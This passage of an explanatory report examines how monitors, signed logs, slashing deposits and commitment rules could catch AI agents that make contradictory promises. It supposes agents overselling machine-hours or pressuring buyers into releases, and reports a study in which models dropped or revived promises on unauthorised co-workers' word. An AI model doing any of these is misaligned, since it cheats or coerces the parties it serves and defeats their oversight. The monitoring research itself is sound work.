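Ben-David and Nayak point out that the lower number of parties is enough only for weak agreement, in which the parties may settle on a value that a faulty party proposed. If only honest parties' values may count, an asynchronous system needs n > 3f even when the worst fault is a crash. B and C could therefore agree on the contents of entry 12 even though the entry is false.

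### Detecting the lie afterwards

Parties that lack trusted hardware can still arrange to catch a liar later. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) illustrates its system with a problem much like the agent's. A server has 10 units of storage and grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant looks correct to the client who receives it, and the clients can discover the fault only if they cooperate.

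PeerReview has every computer keep a log in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. When the server sends a grant, it attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point. The client forwards this statement to a group of witnesses. (PeerReview's witnesses also do the work of monitors, because they read the entries.)

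The server might keep a separate log for each client, so that each log looks valid on its own. To detect this, the witnesses take the lowest- and highest-numbered statements they have collected and demand all the log entries in between. A single log will match every statement in that range. If the server kept two logs, at least one statement won't match, and the witnesses can show that statement to anyone as proof.

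Once a single log is established, the witnesses run a trusted copy of the server's program on the inputs recorded there. The program would not have granted 5 units with only 2 left, so its output differs from the log, which exposes the server. A server that honestly recorded both grants in one log would pass the check for multiple logs but fail this replay.

The method needs at least one honest witness for each faulty computer, and it detects a lie only after the lie has affected an honest party. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is not enough where the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. PeerReview also cannot prove that a silent computer is at fault, because the network may have lost its messages. Other computers can only treat it as suspect until it answers. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine* proves that an irrevocable accusation must rest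 on something the accused did, because otherwise an honest party could be convicted for being slow. It also finds that, in networks without timing guarantees, equivocation is easier to detect than a message the sender should not have sent given what it had received.

Most of the delay PeerReview adds comes from signatures. In tests on a local network with 2007 hardware, it raised the average round trip for an empty request to a file server from 78 to 1,624 microseconds. The added delay matters when neighbouring machines exchange many small requests, but hardly at all over the internet. In an email system with five witnesses per computer, PeerReview raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

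### Entry 17 can still contradict entry 12

Suppose the agent uses a trusted counter, logs a promise of 70 hours to B as entry 12, makes four unrelated promises, and then logs a promise of 60 hours to C as entry 17. Every attestation is valid, no number is missing, and all readers see the same sequence. The agent has still promised 130 hours when it has only 100, because the counter only prevents it from giving two messages the same number.

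The counter makes the conflict easier to find, because C can see that 16 entries came before its own and can demand to read them. Deciding whether any of them conflicts with entry 17 is a separate task. PeerReview can make that judgment for storage because a program specifies exactly when the server may grant a request. No program specifies the one correct promise for an agent that negotiates in ordinary language, so a monitor needs some other rule. Haeberlen and colleagues note that other methods can replace the replay while the tamper-evident record stays the same, and give the example of a court examining the record of a disputed election.

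A written rule may also miss the behaviour that people care about. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a storage system whose users may declare any amount of space, including none. A user who declares zero and stores nothing follows the rules but defeats the purpose of the system. Similarly, if an agent with only 100 machine-hours for Friday were free to declare 200, it could promise 130 without breaking any rule about totals.

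Trusted hardware could also reject conflicting entries, as a log's operator could. Ben-David and Nayak mention the policy-enforced tuple space, a form of shared memory that accepts or rejects each entry based on its existing entries. Such a memory could reject any promise that took Friday's total above 100 hours, but like the operator, it would need accurate information about the agent's capacity and every release.

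## Can an agent be fined automatically for signing contradictory promises?

An agent can lock up money in advance as a deposit, which it forfeits automatically if anyone produces two versions of entry 12 that it signed. The deposit makes signing both versions expensive, whereas a trusted counter makes it impossible. Blockchain developers call this forfeiture slashing, and the Ethereum blockchain has used it since 2020.

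### Three offences that two signatures can prove

Ethereum relies on participants called validators to agree on its ledger. Each validator deposits at least 32 ETH. They take turns proposing blocks, one per short time slot, and each votes once per epoch (about six minutes). In each vote, a validator names two checkpoints in the ledger, a source that it treats as settled and a later target that it wants to settle next.

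A validator loses money if it signs any of these pairs:

- two different blocks for the same slot
- two different votes with the same target epoch (a double vote)
- two votes where the span from source to target in one encloses the span in the other (a surround vote), such as a vote from epoch 3 to epoch 6 and another from 4 to 5

The surround vote is the least obvious offence. A validator that votes from epoch 4 to epoch 5 is treating epoch 4 as settled. If it also votes from epoch 3 to epoch 6, it supports a history in which the step from 4 to 5 need not have happened. If enough validators did the same, the network could settle two incompatible histories.

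eth2book.info's *Predicates* explains the one-line logical test for votes. Two votes by one validator, with source epochs s₁ and s₂ and target epochs t₁ and t₂, are an offence if the votes differ and t₁ = t₂, or if s₁ < s₂ and t₂ < t₁. The program can check this with only the two messages and the validator's public key, regardless of what the validator intended or which history was right.

Anyone who finds such a pair can send it to the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. That validator puts the pair in its block, and the other validators check the signatures and repeat the comparison before accepting the block. The program then deducts a first penalty, starts removing the offender from the set of validators, and keeps the rest of its deposit locked for about 36 days.

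The proposer earns a reward for including the evidence. According to Benjamin Edgington's *Slashing* on eth2book.info, the code also provides a separate reward for whoever finds the evidence, but proposers currently collect both because they could easily steal someone else's report. The system therefore depends on volunteers to search for offences, though it needs only one, and there seem to have been enough so far.

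### What an offender loses

The current amounts date from an upgrade in May 2025, and Ethereum's *Electra*, the official specification, gives the code. Let B be the offender's balance, T the total that all validators have at stake, and S the total balance of all validators slashed in a window of about 36 days, half before the offence and half after. Then

first penalty = B / 4096

later charge = min(B, 3 × S × B / T)

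On a balance of 32 ETH, the first penalty is 32 / 4096, or about 0.0078 ETH. The program takes the later penalty 18 days after the slashing, and the size of that penalty depends on how many other validators the network slashed in the same window.

| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Later charge on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ETH | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
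| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The first row comes from *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* (Modali and Natale, 2025), which assumes about 1.07 million validators. A slashed validator also loses about 0.05 ETH for the votes it misses while its money is locked, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. A lone offender therefore loses about 0.06 ETH in total, less than 0.2% of its deposit.

Older descriptions give much higher first penalties because, before the 2025 upgrade, the network immediately took 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH. It also rounded the later charge down to a whole number of ETH, which in practice had always made it zero. As of late November 2026, the next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

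The later charge rises with S because a single validator can do little damage. Settling a checkpoint takes votes from validators with two thirds of the stake. Any two groups of that size share at least a third of the stake, for the same reason that two large enough groups of witnesses must share a member. Settling two incompatible histories therefore takes offences by validators with at least a third of the stake, the point at which the charge reaches the whole balance. mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, called this charge the system's main economic guarantee and wanted to remove the first penalty. They also proposed making the later charge grow with the square of S, which would have cut it from 3% to 0.09% of the balance when 1% of stake was slashed. The upgrade kept the simpler formula.

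### Most offenders made a mistake

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators for conflicting votes. Most of the operators were linked to the infrastructure company Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Preston Vanloon, an Ethereum developer, said such errors usually happen when someone runs the same validator keys in more than one place, and agreed that a mistake while moving a validator might have caused this one. CryptoSlate reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH and estimated a total loss of $52,000 if the others lost as much. But a first penalty of 0.3 ETH implies a balance of about 1,200 ETH, so the other losses may have been much smaller.

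CryptoSlate reports 525 slashed validators since 2020, about one for every 2,000 active in May 2025. As far as Edgington can determine, all but one of the slashings happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to keep a backup running. The exception was a deliberate attack. A rule based only on signatures therefore punishes careless operators along with dishonest ones. These counts don't measure how well slashing deters attacks, because an attack that someone decided against leaves no record.

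An honest validator can protect itself by keeping a database of everything it has signed and checking each new message against it, as *VC Slashing Protection* recommends. This protection fails if two machines hold the same key but keep separate databases. A 2014 post in the Bitcoin developers' discussion *Fidelity bonds for decentralized instant confirmation guarantees* warned that a user might trigger a penalty by loading one wallet on two machines, or by resending a payment after a crash.

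AI agents would be especially prone to this, because a company can run many copies of an agent at once. If two copies share a key and each has entry 11 recorded as the latest, one may sign a promise to B as entry 12 while the other signs a promise to C, also as entry 12. To avoid this, the copies would have to check one shared database before signing anything.

### Signatures that reveal the signer's key

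Ethereum can compare two messages because its validators run a program that does so. Another approach builds the penalty into the signature, so anyone who sees two contradictory messages can calculate the signer's secret key.

The idea comes from a well-known weakness in Schnorr signatures. The agent has a secret key x and picks a new secret number k for each message. It publishes a value R computed from k, from which nobody can in practice recover k. Hashing R together with the message gives a number e, which anyone can calculate. The signature consists of R and

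s = k + e·x mod q

where q is a large prime number and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. One signature doesn't reveal x, because the equation has two unknowns, k and x. But if the agent uses the same k for two messages, there are two equations with the same two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂) mod q

Take q = 23, x = 7 and k = 5. Suppose the promise to B gives e₁ = 3 and the promise to C gives e₂ = 9.

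- s₁ = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 3.
- s₂ = 5 + 9 × 7 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 22.
- x = (3 − 22) / (3 − 9) = (−19) / (−6) = 19 / 6.

Dividing by 6 here means multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q = 23. Multiplying 19 × 4 gives 76, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the agent's secret key x is 7. Real systems use a q of about 78 digits, but the calculation is the same.

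An agent would normally avoid the problem by picking a new k for each signature. To turn the weakness into a penalty, buyers could require the agent to publish one R in advance for each entry number, and reject any entry that uses a different one. The agent could then sign each entry once without risk, but signing a second version would reveal its private key.

Poettering and Stebila proposed double-authentication-preventing signatures, which generalize this. Each message has a subject, such as "entry 12", and content. An agent can safely sign messages on any number of subjects, but if it signs two messages with the same subject and different content, anyone can extract its key.

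*Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) describes a related tool called accountable assertions. It uses a special hash function that takes a statement m and a filler number r. Only the holder of the secret key α can find two different pairs with the same hash, and anyone who sees two such pairs can calculate α = (m₀ − m₁) / (r₁ − r₀) mod q. Each subject has a place in a huge tree, and each place has a preset hash made from a secret dummy statement. To assert a real statement, the agent uses its key to find a filler that gives the preset hash. If it asserts a second statement in the same place, readers have two pairs with the same hash and can calculate the key. If the agent changes the preset hash, it produces a matching pair higher up the tree, which also reveals the key.

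On a laptop processor, making an assertion took about 9 milliseconds and checking one took about 4. Each assertion is 4,160 bytes, which is much larger than an ordinary signature but small enough to store in a log of promises.

### Deposits that the leaked key unlocks

Losing a key matters only if the key is worth something, so Ruffing and colleagues tie it to a deposit of bitcoins. Until a chosen date, spending the coins requires signatures from both the agent and a named beneficiary. After that date, the agent can take them back alone. B and C send the assertions they receive to the beneficiary. If the beneficiary gets two different versions of entry 12, it calculates the agent's key, signs for both itself and the agent, and takes the deposit.

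This roundabout method suits Bitcoin because its simple scripts can check signatures but can't check whether two statements contradict each other. Ruffing and colleagues point out that ordinary signatures are enough evidence on a blockchain with a more powerful programming language.

One of their examples closely resembles the problem B and C face. A passenger pays for bus rides from a prepaid deposit, but the buses are offline and compare records only at night, so she could show two buses the same proof of her balance and spend the same money twice. To prevent this, each balance has a revision number, and the passenger has to assert a fresh random number from the bus under that revision. If she asserts two numbers under the same revision, the company can extract her key that night and take the whole deposit, which includes a penalty of at least the price of a day ticket.

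Yu, Thang and colleagues (2017) observe in *Fair deposits against double-spending for Bitcoin transactions* that the debtor can undermine the scheme by colluding with the beneficiary, who takes the deposit and hands it back. Even an honest beneficiary owes the victim nothing. They propose a deposit that also requires the victim's signature for its release once the cheating is discovered. One part compensates the victim, and a smaller part pays the beneficiary for detecting the offence. If C held such a deposit, the agent and its accomplice could not withdraw the money without C's signature.

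Ruffing and colleagues also describe a deposit with no named beneficiary. If the key leaks, anyone can try to claim the coins after the expiry date, and the miner who produces the next block will probably get them. An agent that also mines might win its own money back. An agent with a quarter of the network's computing power would succeed a third of the time, so the deposit would have to be one and a half times the intended penalty.

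Ethereum's current rules leave a small loophole of the same kind. The reward for including evidence equals the first penalty, 1/4096 of the offender's balance, so a friendly proposer could refund that penalty in full. The offender would still lose the later charge and the penalties for missed votes, because Ethereum destroys that money.

Unlike a fine, revealing an agent's key lets anyone sign promises in its name, so a new signature no longer proves anything. Entries that witnesses countersigned before the leak would still count as evidence. But an honest agent with a faulty backup would lose its identity as well as its deposit.

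### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the agent gains g by cheating and is caught with probability p. If caught, it loses its deposit D and future business worth R. Its expected profit from cheating is g − p(D + R), so cheating doesn't pay if

p(D + R) ≥ g

or, solved for the deposit, D ≥ g/p − R. The condition assumes that the agent cares only about its average profit and keeps g even when caught.

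In the machine-hours example, suppose buyers pay $10 an hour in advance and can't get refunds. An honest agent sells 100 hours for $1,000. An agent that promises 70 hours to B and 60 to C collects $1,300 for the same 100 hours, so g is $300. If R is $100, the agent has to deposit at least $200 when detection is certain, $500 when p is one half, and $2,900 when p is one in ten.

The relevant p is the chance that someone submits valid proof while the deposit is still locked, so suspicion on C's part isn't enough. An Ethereum validator remains liable for about 27 hours after it stops serving. Similarly, an agent's deposit for Friday should stay locked until the log has published every promise for that day and monitors have had time to compare them.

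Researchers disagree about p, the probability that an offence is penalised, even on Ethereum, where all the relevant messages have a standard form. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, claimed that more than 75% of offences had escaped a penalty. An online reply with the same title disputes this. Its author and others could not verify the claim, and the reply tries to disprove one of the cases with data from the author's own Ethereum node. If only a quarter of offences led to a penalty, the agent's deposit would have to be $1,100.

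The gain also has to be added up over every promise that the deposit covers, because the agent can lose the deposit only once. If the agent sells 60 hours to each of ten buyers as well as B's 70, it collects payment for 570 hours that it can't supply. Then g is $5,700, and if p is one half, the deposit has to be $11,300. Buyers could keep g down by checking the log before they pay. R may also be close to zero for an agent that can start again under a new name, although requiring a new deposit for each name would make that more expensive.

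Ethereum's light penalty for isolated offences would not work here. It suits Ethereum because a single validator that votes twice barely affects the network, but an agent that oversells its machines harms C just as much whether or not other agents are honest. The fine for a first offence would therefore have to exceed the gain from overselling, and an honest operator whose two copies both signed entry 12 would face the same heavy fine.

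### Which promises can be slashed

In *Oracles, Bonds, and Attestation Chains*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, Jeremy (2021) concedes that bonds of this kind can't directly punish someone for signing the wrong thing, only for changing an answer. An agent that promises B 70 hours of machine time and then uses the machines itself has signed nothing contradictory, so slashing can't enforce the promise. Slashing can detect a conflict between two promises only if they are written so that the contradiction is visible from their texts.

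| Promise | What the program compares | Can two signatures prove an offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Any text signed as entry 12 | Entry numbers | Yes, if the texts differ |
| Machine 7 from 09:00 to 12:00, for one buyer only | Machine and times | Yes, if two bookings overlap |
| 70 of Friday's 100 hours | Nothing that identifies particular hours | No |
| Friday's hours numbered 1 to 70 | The number of each hour | Yes, if two buyers get the same number |
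| 60 hours if B cancels | Nothing, unless B's decision is also on record | No |
| "Priority on Friday" | Nothing with a fixed meaning | No |

Checking the booking of machine 7 is like checking for a surround vote, because the program only has to compare the ends of two intervals. A promise of 70 hours is harder to check, but numbering the hours solves much of the problem. If each promise has to list particular hours from 1 to 100, the agent can't promise 70 to B and 60 to C without listing at least 30 of them twice. Any hour that appears on both signed lists proves the offence, so the program doesn't have to add up the hours.

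Numbering the hours also catches the three promises of 40 hours to B, C and D, which conflict only as a group. The promises total 120 hours but only 100 are available, so at least one hour must appear in two of the lists. The two signed promises that list it are enough to prove the offence.

Someone other than the agent has to set the list of hours, or the agent could invent an hour 101. Promising particular hours also gives the agent less flexibility. If a machine breaks down, an agent that promised 70 unspecified hours can move B's work to another machine, but one that promised particular hours has to change the promise.

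The program also needs a way to recognise legitimate changes. If B gives hour 41 back on Wednesday and the agent then promises it to C, the two signed promises look exactly like an offence. Ruffing and colleagues suggest a partial solution for storage systems: identify each statement by an object and a revision number. The agent would promise hour 41 to B under revision 1 and to C under revision 2. But if the agent could start a new revision whenever it liked, it could sell the same hour repeatedly without reusing a number, so the program would also have to check that B had signed a release.

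## When is a second promise a revision and not a contradiction?

If the agent promises hour 41 to B and later to C, the promises conflict only if B had not already given the hour back. To check this, a monitor needs rules for how a promise can change after the agent makes it and who is entitled to make each change.

### The life of a commitment

Multi-agent systems researchers have studied these changes since the 1990s. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) treats promises as generally revocable and argues that the terms for revoking one matter as much as the terms for satisfying it. Each of Singh's commitments has a debtor, a creditor, and a context, which is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. For the machine-hours, the context might be the marketplace where the agent sells them. The table lists Singh's six operations, plus activation and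 expiry from later work.

| Change | What happens | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The promise begins | The debtor |
| Activate | The condition comes true | Whoever fulfils it, such as B by paying |
| Keep | The promised result comes about | The debtor, by acting |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | The creditor or the context |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the context's rules allow it |
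| Delegate | Someone else becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | Someone else becomes the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the context |
| Expire | The condition fails to come true in time | Nobody |

The effect of a cancellation depends on when the debtor makes it. According to Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor that cancels before the condition holds merely ends the commitment, but one that cancels afterwards violates it. If the agent offers B 70 hours on condition that B pays by Thursday, it may be able to withdraw on Tuesday, but not once B has paid. (The two could also agree in advance that the agent may withdraw for a fee.)

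Expiry also differs from violation. *Tosca* (2017) describes a merchant who quotes a price. The customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship the goods. The commitment expires if the customer doesn't pay in time, but the merchant violates it if the customer pays and the goods don't ship in time. In the same way, if B misses its Thursday deadline, the agent can sell the 70 hours to someone else without B's signature.

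Delegation is harder for a monitor to interpret. Suppose the agent arranges for another data centre to supply B. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), the original debtor starts the delegation and stays committed unless it separately cancels. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) also keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible. A cautious monitor would therefore count B's 70 hours against the agent until B released the agent, even after the other data centre logged its own promise.

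If B instead assigns its hours to another buyer, E, the agent still owes only 70 hours, but E must now sign any release. A monitor that missed the assignment would count 140 hours and might accept a release from B, which no longer had the right to give one.

Systems also use the same words differently. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) defines nine statuses for tasks that AI agents delegate to one another. There, "cancelled" means that the party owed the work has ended the commitment, whereas in Singh's scheme the debtor, the party that owes the work, cancels. A monitor that reads entries from both systems should check who signed the change rather than rely on its label.

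### A test for revisions

When one debtor makes two incompatible promises, a monitor could treat the second as a revision if the creditor of the first, or someone entitled to act for that creditor, signed a release before the debtor made the second. Otherwise, if the first promise is still in force, the monitor could treat the two as a conflict.

Suppose entry 7 of the shared log records the agent's promise of 70 hours to B. On Wednesday, B agrees to release the agent from that promise, and the agent promises 60 hours to C. The log can record these steps in three ways.

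| What happens on Wednesday | Live total in the log | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B's release enters the log at 10:00 and the promise to C at 10:10 | 70, then 0, then 60 | Revision |
| The promise to C enters the log at 10:00 and B signs and publishes a release at 10:10 | 70, then 130, then 60 | Conflict lasting ten minutes |
| B signs a release at 10:00, the promise to C enters the log at 10:10, and the release enters at 10:20 | 70, then 130, then 60 | Revision, if B really signed at 10:00 |

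If the agent promises Friday to C before B's release, the release ends the conflict, but the agent still oversold Friday for ten minutes. Perhaps nobody lost anything, but a later buyer may want to know, especially if the agent oversells often.

The late release is difficult because the entries appear in the same order as when the agent really oversold. The only difference is the time stated in the release, which B can choose freely. Suppose the agent oversells on Wednesday, C complains on Thursday, and the agent then offers B a refund in return for a release dated Wednesday at 10:00. B's signature is genuine, but the log proves only that the release existed by Thursday, when it appeared there.

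The agent can prove the order by including a hash of B's signed release in its promise to C. The release must then have existed before the agent signed the promise. The hash must cover B's signature as well as the wording. Otherwise, the agent could write a release itself, put its hash in the promise to C, and get B to sign later. An independent time-stamping service could also sign the release at 10:00, provided readers trust the service.

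With either kind of proof, the monitor can treat the excess as provisional until the release appears. Without either, the monitor should report a conflict. This will sometimes be unfair to an honest agent that published a release late, but the agent could have avoided this by adding one hash.

When promises conflict only as a group, the monitor applies the same test to the total for that Friday. It excludes a released promise from that total only if the release provably came before the newest promise.

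A common order of entries also helps when messages cross. In an example from Chopra and Singh, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12 and then cancels while her payment is on its way. Alice believes she has bought the book, and the seller believes the offer has ended. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either view, so the parties have to agree in advance whether a payment or a cancellation takes priority. A log would need such a rule too, because the payment may happen outside the log.

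### What each entry has to contain

Suppose B now wants 40 hours instead of 70. In Chopra and Singh's scheme, a release from part of a promise has no effect while the larger promise stands, so B has to release the agent from all 70 hours and the agent has to make a new promise of 40. If the release enters the log first, B briefly has no claim to any hours. If the new promise enters first, the monitor adds 70 and 40 and reports a false conflict. The two parties can avoid both problems by signing a single entry that replaces the old promise with the new one.

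| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment identifier | Order 311 | A monitor can't tell a repeated entry from a second promise |
| Validity period | B pays by Thursday and the agent supplies the hours on Friday | An expired offer continues to count against the agent |
| Entry replaced | Hash of entry 7 | A monitor counts both the 70 hours and the 40 |
| Creditor's signature | B's signature | The agent can reduce its own promise |
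| Keys that may sign a release | B's key and its purchasing manager's | A monitor can't tell whose release is valid |

Chopra and Singh object to commitment identifiers. If a seller promises one book for $12 and, in a second commitment, promises another book for the same $12, a buyer who pays should get both. A program can easily infer this from the contents of the commitments, but with identifiers, it must track which commitments the combined promise came from. Chopra and Singh prefer to attach identifiers to the goods and payments. A monitor can use either method, as long as a release refers to the same order as the promise.

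Nguyen and colleagues give every delegated task an identifier and a version number. A change takes effect only when both parties have agreed to the new version, and messages from anyone without authority change nothing. However, their agents keep local records and order events only within each agreement. That would not be enough here, because B's release and the promise to C belong to different agreements. The shared log records which came first.

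### How KERI separates key changes from duplicity

Buyers sometimes have to replace their keys, and a monitor needs to know which key was valid when B signed a release. Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) handles a similar problem for digital identities. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) gives each identity its own append-only log of key changes. The identity's owner commits to the next set of keys in advance without revealing them, and can later regain control by switching to those keys. A thief who has only the current key can't make a valid switch.

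In KERI, duplicity means inconsistent versions of one identity's log. To detect it, a computer that checks the log follows a rule that WebOfTrust's *First seen* states as "First seen, always seen, never unseen". The computer accepts the first valid event it receives for the next position and never discards that event, so a different event for the same position would expose the duplicity. Because two computers might receive different events first, KERI also has witnesses and a procedure for them to agree. The specification has separate rules for recovery events that supersede others at the same position.

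The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Q and A Security* explains that others stop trusting an identity once they detect duplicity. KERI doesn't protect an owner who carelessly creates a second log with the same keys, whereas a public ledger would prevent this mistake.

KERI can verify that a key change is genuine because the owner specified the test in advance. A log of promises can verify releases in the same way if each promise lists the keys that may sign its release. The main difference is that a debtor should not be able to authorise its own release, whereas an owner can authorise changes to its own keys.

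### Creditors under pressure

B's signature on a release doesn't prove that B signed willingly. Suppose B has paid in advance and the agent finds a buyer who will pay more. The agent could refuse to refund B unless B signs a release, knowing that B would otherwise have to wait months to recover the money through a court. If B signs, the monitor will classify the change as an ordinary revision.

The agent could even require every buyer to sign a release at the time of purchase, then keep the release unpublished until it wanted to drop the promise. The release would be genuine and signed in time, so a hash in the next buyer's promise wouldn't expose the trick. The log could guard against this by giving B a short period to object before a release took effect, though the agent would have to wait that long to resell the hours. Monitors could also look for agents whose buyers release them unusually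 often just before a more expensive sale. This pattern wouldn't prove that the agent had pressured its buyers, but it would give the marketplace a reason to investigate.

An AI agent that buys on B's behalf may also give in too easily. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents acting for one party gave in to the other.

### Do AI agents know who may release them?

Wei and colleagues studied the debtor's side of this problem with scripted company chats in which an AI agent promises a colleague to do a task. In most of the 1,440 episodes, someone later cancels. It may be the colleague, a person the colleague named to decide, another co-worker, the colleague's manager or a bot. Some cancel directly, while others hint at it or report that the colleague no longer needs the task. The results for six models come from 1,080 episodes, and the team used the rest to develop its prompts.

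Like the smallest Qwen model, the other small models often carried out promises after a valid release. The larger models tended to drop promises without a valid release. When they had no instructions on who could cancel and a co-worker told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some of these failures would have happened without the co-worker, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17%.

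Five of the six models also revived a cancelled promise on a co-worker's word in at least 67% of runs. On a log, the equivalent would be the agent treating B's 70 hours as in force again because C said so.

The researchers then gave the models a record of each promise and who it was owed to. The models dropped fewer promises without permission, but three models became more likely to carry out promises they had been released from, because the record still listed those promises as open. For Gemma-4-12B, that rate rose from 53% to 74%, but fell to 32% when the record also showed releases. A log that agents consult before acting would therefore need to show prominently which promises are no longer in force.

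When five models kept their own ledgers without a policy on who could release them from a commitment, they recorded invalid releases as valid in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. A one-paragraph policy made the ledger much more useful for one model, gpt-6-luna. Its strict accuracy was 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger. Strict accuracy required the right action and, in some cases, a message telling the creditor why the agent had dropped the task. The other four models gained 4 to 10 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

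A shared log could automatically reject invalid releases by requiring the creditor's signature, but the agent might still ignore the log and act on a co-worker's word. Llama-3.1-8B recorded 97% of valid releases in its own ledger but still carried out 24% of the released promises.

The experiment used a synthetic English-language workplace in which only the creditor answered the agent's questions. Most runs used one sample with the models' reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, two smaller models acted on released promises less often, but when given no policy, they dropped more promises on the word of people who had no right to cancel them. One of the eight task types was faulty because the request left out the text of an announcement the agent had to post, but the main findings held without that task type. All the speakers were legitimate members of one team, so the results don't show how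 an agent would respond to a rival company that stood to profit from a false release.

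## How can conditional promises be checked against each other?

Suppose the agent promises 70 hours to B if it rains on Friday and 60 hours to C if it doesn't. It can never owe both, so a monitor has to compare the conditions as well as add up the hours.

### Always, sometimes or never

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, write a conditional commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The antecedent is the condition, and the consequent is what the debtor has to bring about if it holds. The promise to B becomes

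C(agent, B, rain on Friday, 70 machine-hours).

An unconditional promise has an antecedent that always holds. With 100 hours available, two promises can relate in three ways.

| Promise to B | Promise to C | When they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 70 hours | 60 hours | In every case |
| 70 hours if the price rises | 60 hours if demand rises | Only if both rise |
| 70 hours if it rains | 60 hours if it does not | Never |

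In *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, Günay and Yolum define two commitments as conflicting when their antecedents can both hold and their consequents contradict each other. Their example is a conference reviewer who promises to review every paper assigned to her and also promises not to review papers by colleagues. She cannot keep both promises if she is assigned a colleague's paper. She can remove the conflict by narrowing the first promise to assigned papers that are not by colleagues, because the two antecedents then cannot both hold for the same paper.

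To apply this definition, a monitor needs information about which facts exclude each other. Günay and Yolum assume that all agents share a dictionary of the concepts involved. For "if it rains", the dictionary would have to specify where, how much, and whose measurement counts. Someone also has to turn ordinary sentences into antecedents and consequents. Tang and colleagues' software does part of this by labeling who is to act and what triggers the action.

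### A test for any number of promises

Let e stand for a state of the world, such as "rain, and the price rises", and let a stand for everything the agent does on Friday. Number the promises, and call the antecedent of promise i φᵢ and its consequent ψᵢ. The promises are consistent if

for every possible e there is an a such that, for every i, if φᵢ holds in e then a satisfies ψᵢ.

A set of promises passes if, whatever happens, the agent can keep all the promises then in force. The rain pair passes because the agent can supply B in wet weather and C in dry weather. The price-and-demand pair fails because the agent cannot supply 130 hours when price and demand both rise.

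Checking whether conditional promises are consistent is harder than ordinary satisfiability, the problem of finding one set of yes-or-no values that meets a list of requirements. Nobody knows a fast method for every satisfiability problem, but anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. Consistent promises have no such short answer to check, because they need a suitable action for each state, and 30 yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion states. A single bad state is enough to show a conflict, but proving that no action works in that state requires a second search inside the first. Complexity theorists place the general problem in a class called Π₂ᵖ and believe that the hardest problems in that class, including this one, are harder than satisfiability.

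*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) addresses the same difficulty in rules for autonomous systems. In that paper, a conflict is a situation from which every possible continuation breaks a rule. The method looks for an obligation that prohibitions block for its entire time window, which avoids searching all continuations. For instance, the agent might owe B an update to machine 7 between 09:00 and 12:00, but have promised C not to touch the machine before 10:30 and D not to touch it from 10:30 onward. Every conflict the method reports is real, but it misses conflicts that don't block an obligation in this way.

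Günay and Yolum also define a weaker property, feasibility. A set of commitments is feasible if there is some future in which the agent fulfils all of them. Suppose the agent promises B 60 hours and C 30, and a breakdown might cut its capacity from 100 hours to 80. The promises are feasible, because the breakdown may not happen, but they fail the test above because the agent can't supply 90 hours if it does. (Taken literally, the definition would also make the harmless rain pair infeasible, since the agent can never fulfil both.)

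### Acting before the weather is known

The test assumes that the agent learns e before it has to act. If the agent must assign its machines on Thursday, it needs a single plan that works in either weather, and the two parts of the test change places:

there is an a such that, for every possible e and every i, if φᵢ holds in e then a satisfies ψᵢ.

The pair of promises that depend on rain now fails the check, because a plan that is safe in both wet and dry weather has to reserve 70 hours for B and 60 for C, and the agent has only 100.

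This version is stricter but can be easier to compute. If the weather affects only which promises are due, and not what the machines can do, the agent must be ready to keep every promise whose antecedent is possible. A program can check each antecedent separately, discard the promises that can never fall due, and look for one action that satisfies the rest. That takes one satisfiability check per promise and one more at the end. The shortcut fails if the state also changes what an action achieves, for example if rain might flood some of the machines.

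*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019) applies a similar idea to conflicts between agents rather than promises. An agent believes it is in conflict with another if it has no strategy that works in every world it considers possible. New information can rule out some of those worlds, which may remove the conflict. A reliable forecast on Wednesday would do this for the rain pair. A log entry for a conditional promise should therefore state when the parties will know whether the condition holds, and the agent's deadline for acting.

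### Why checking pairs is not enough

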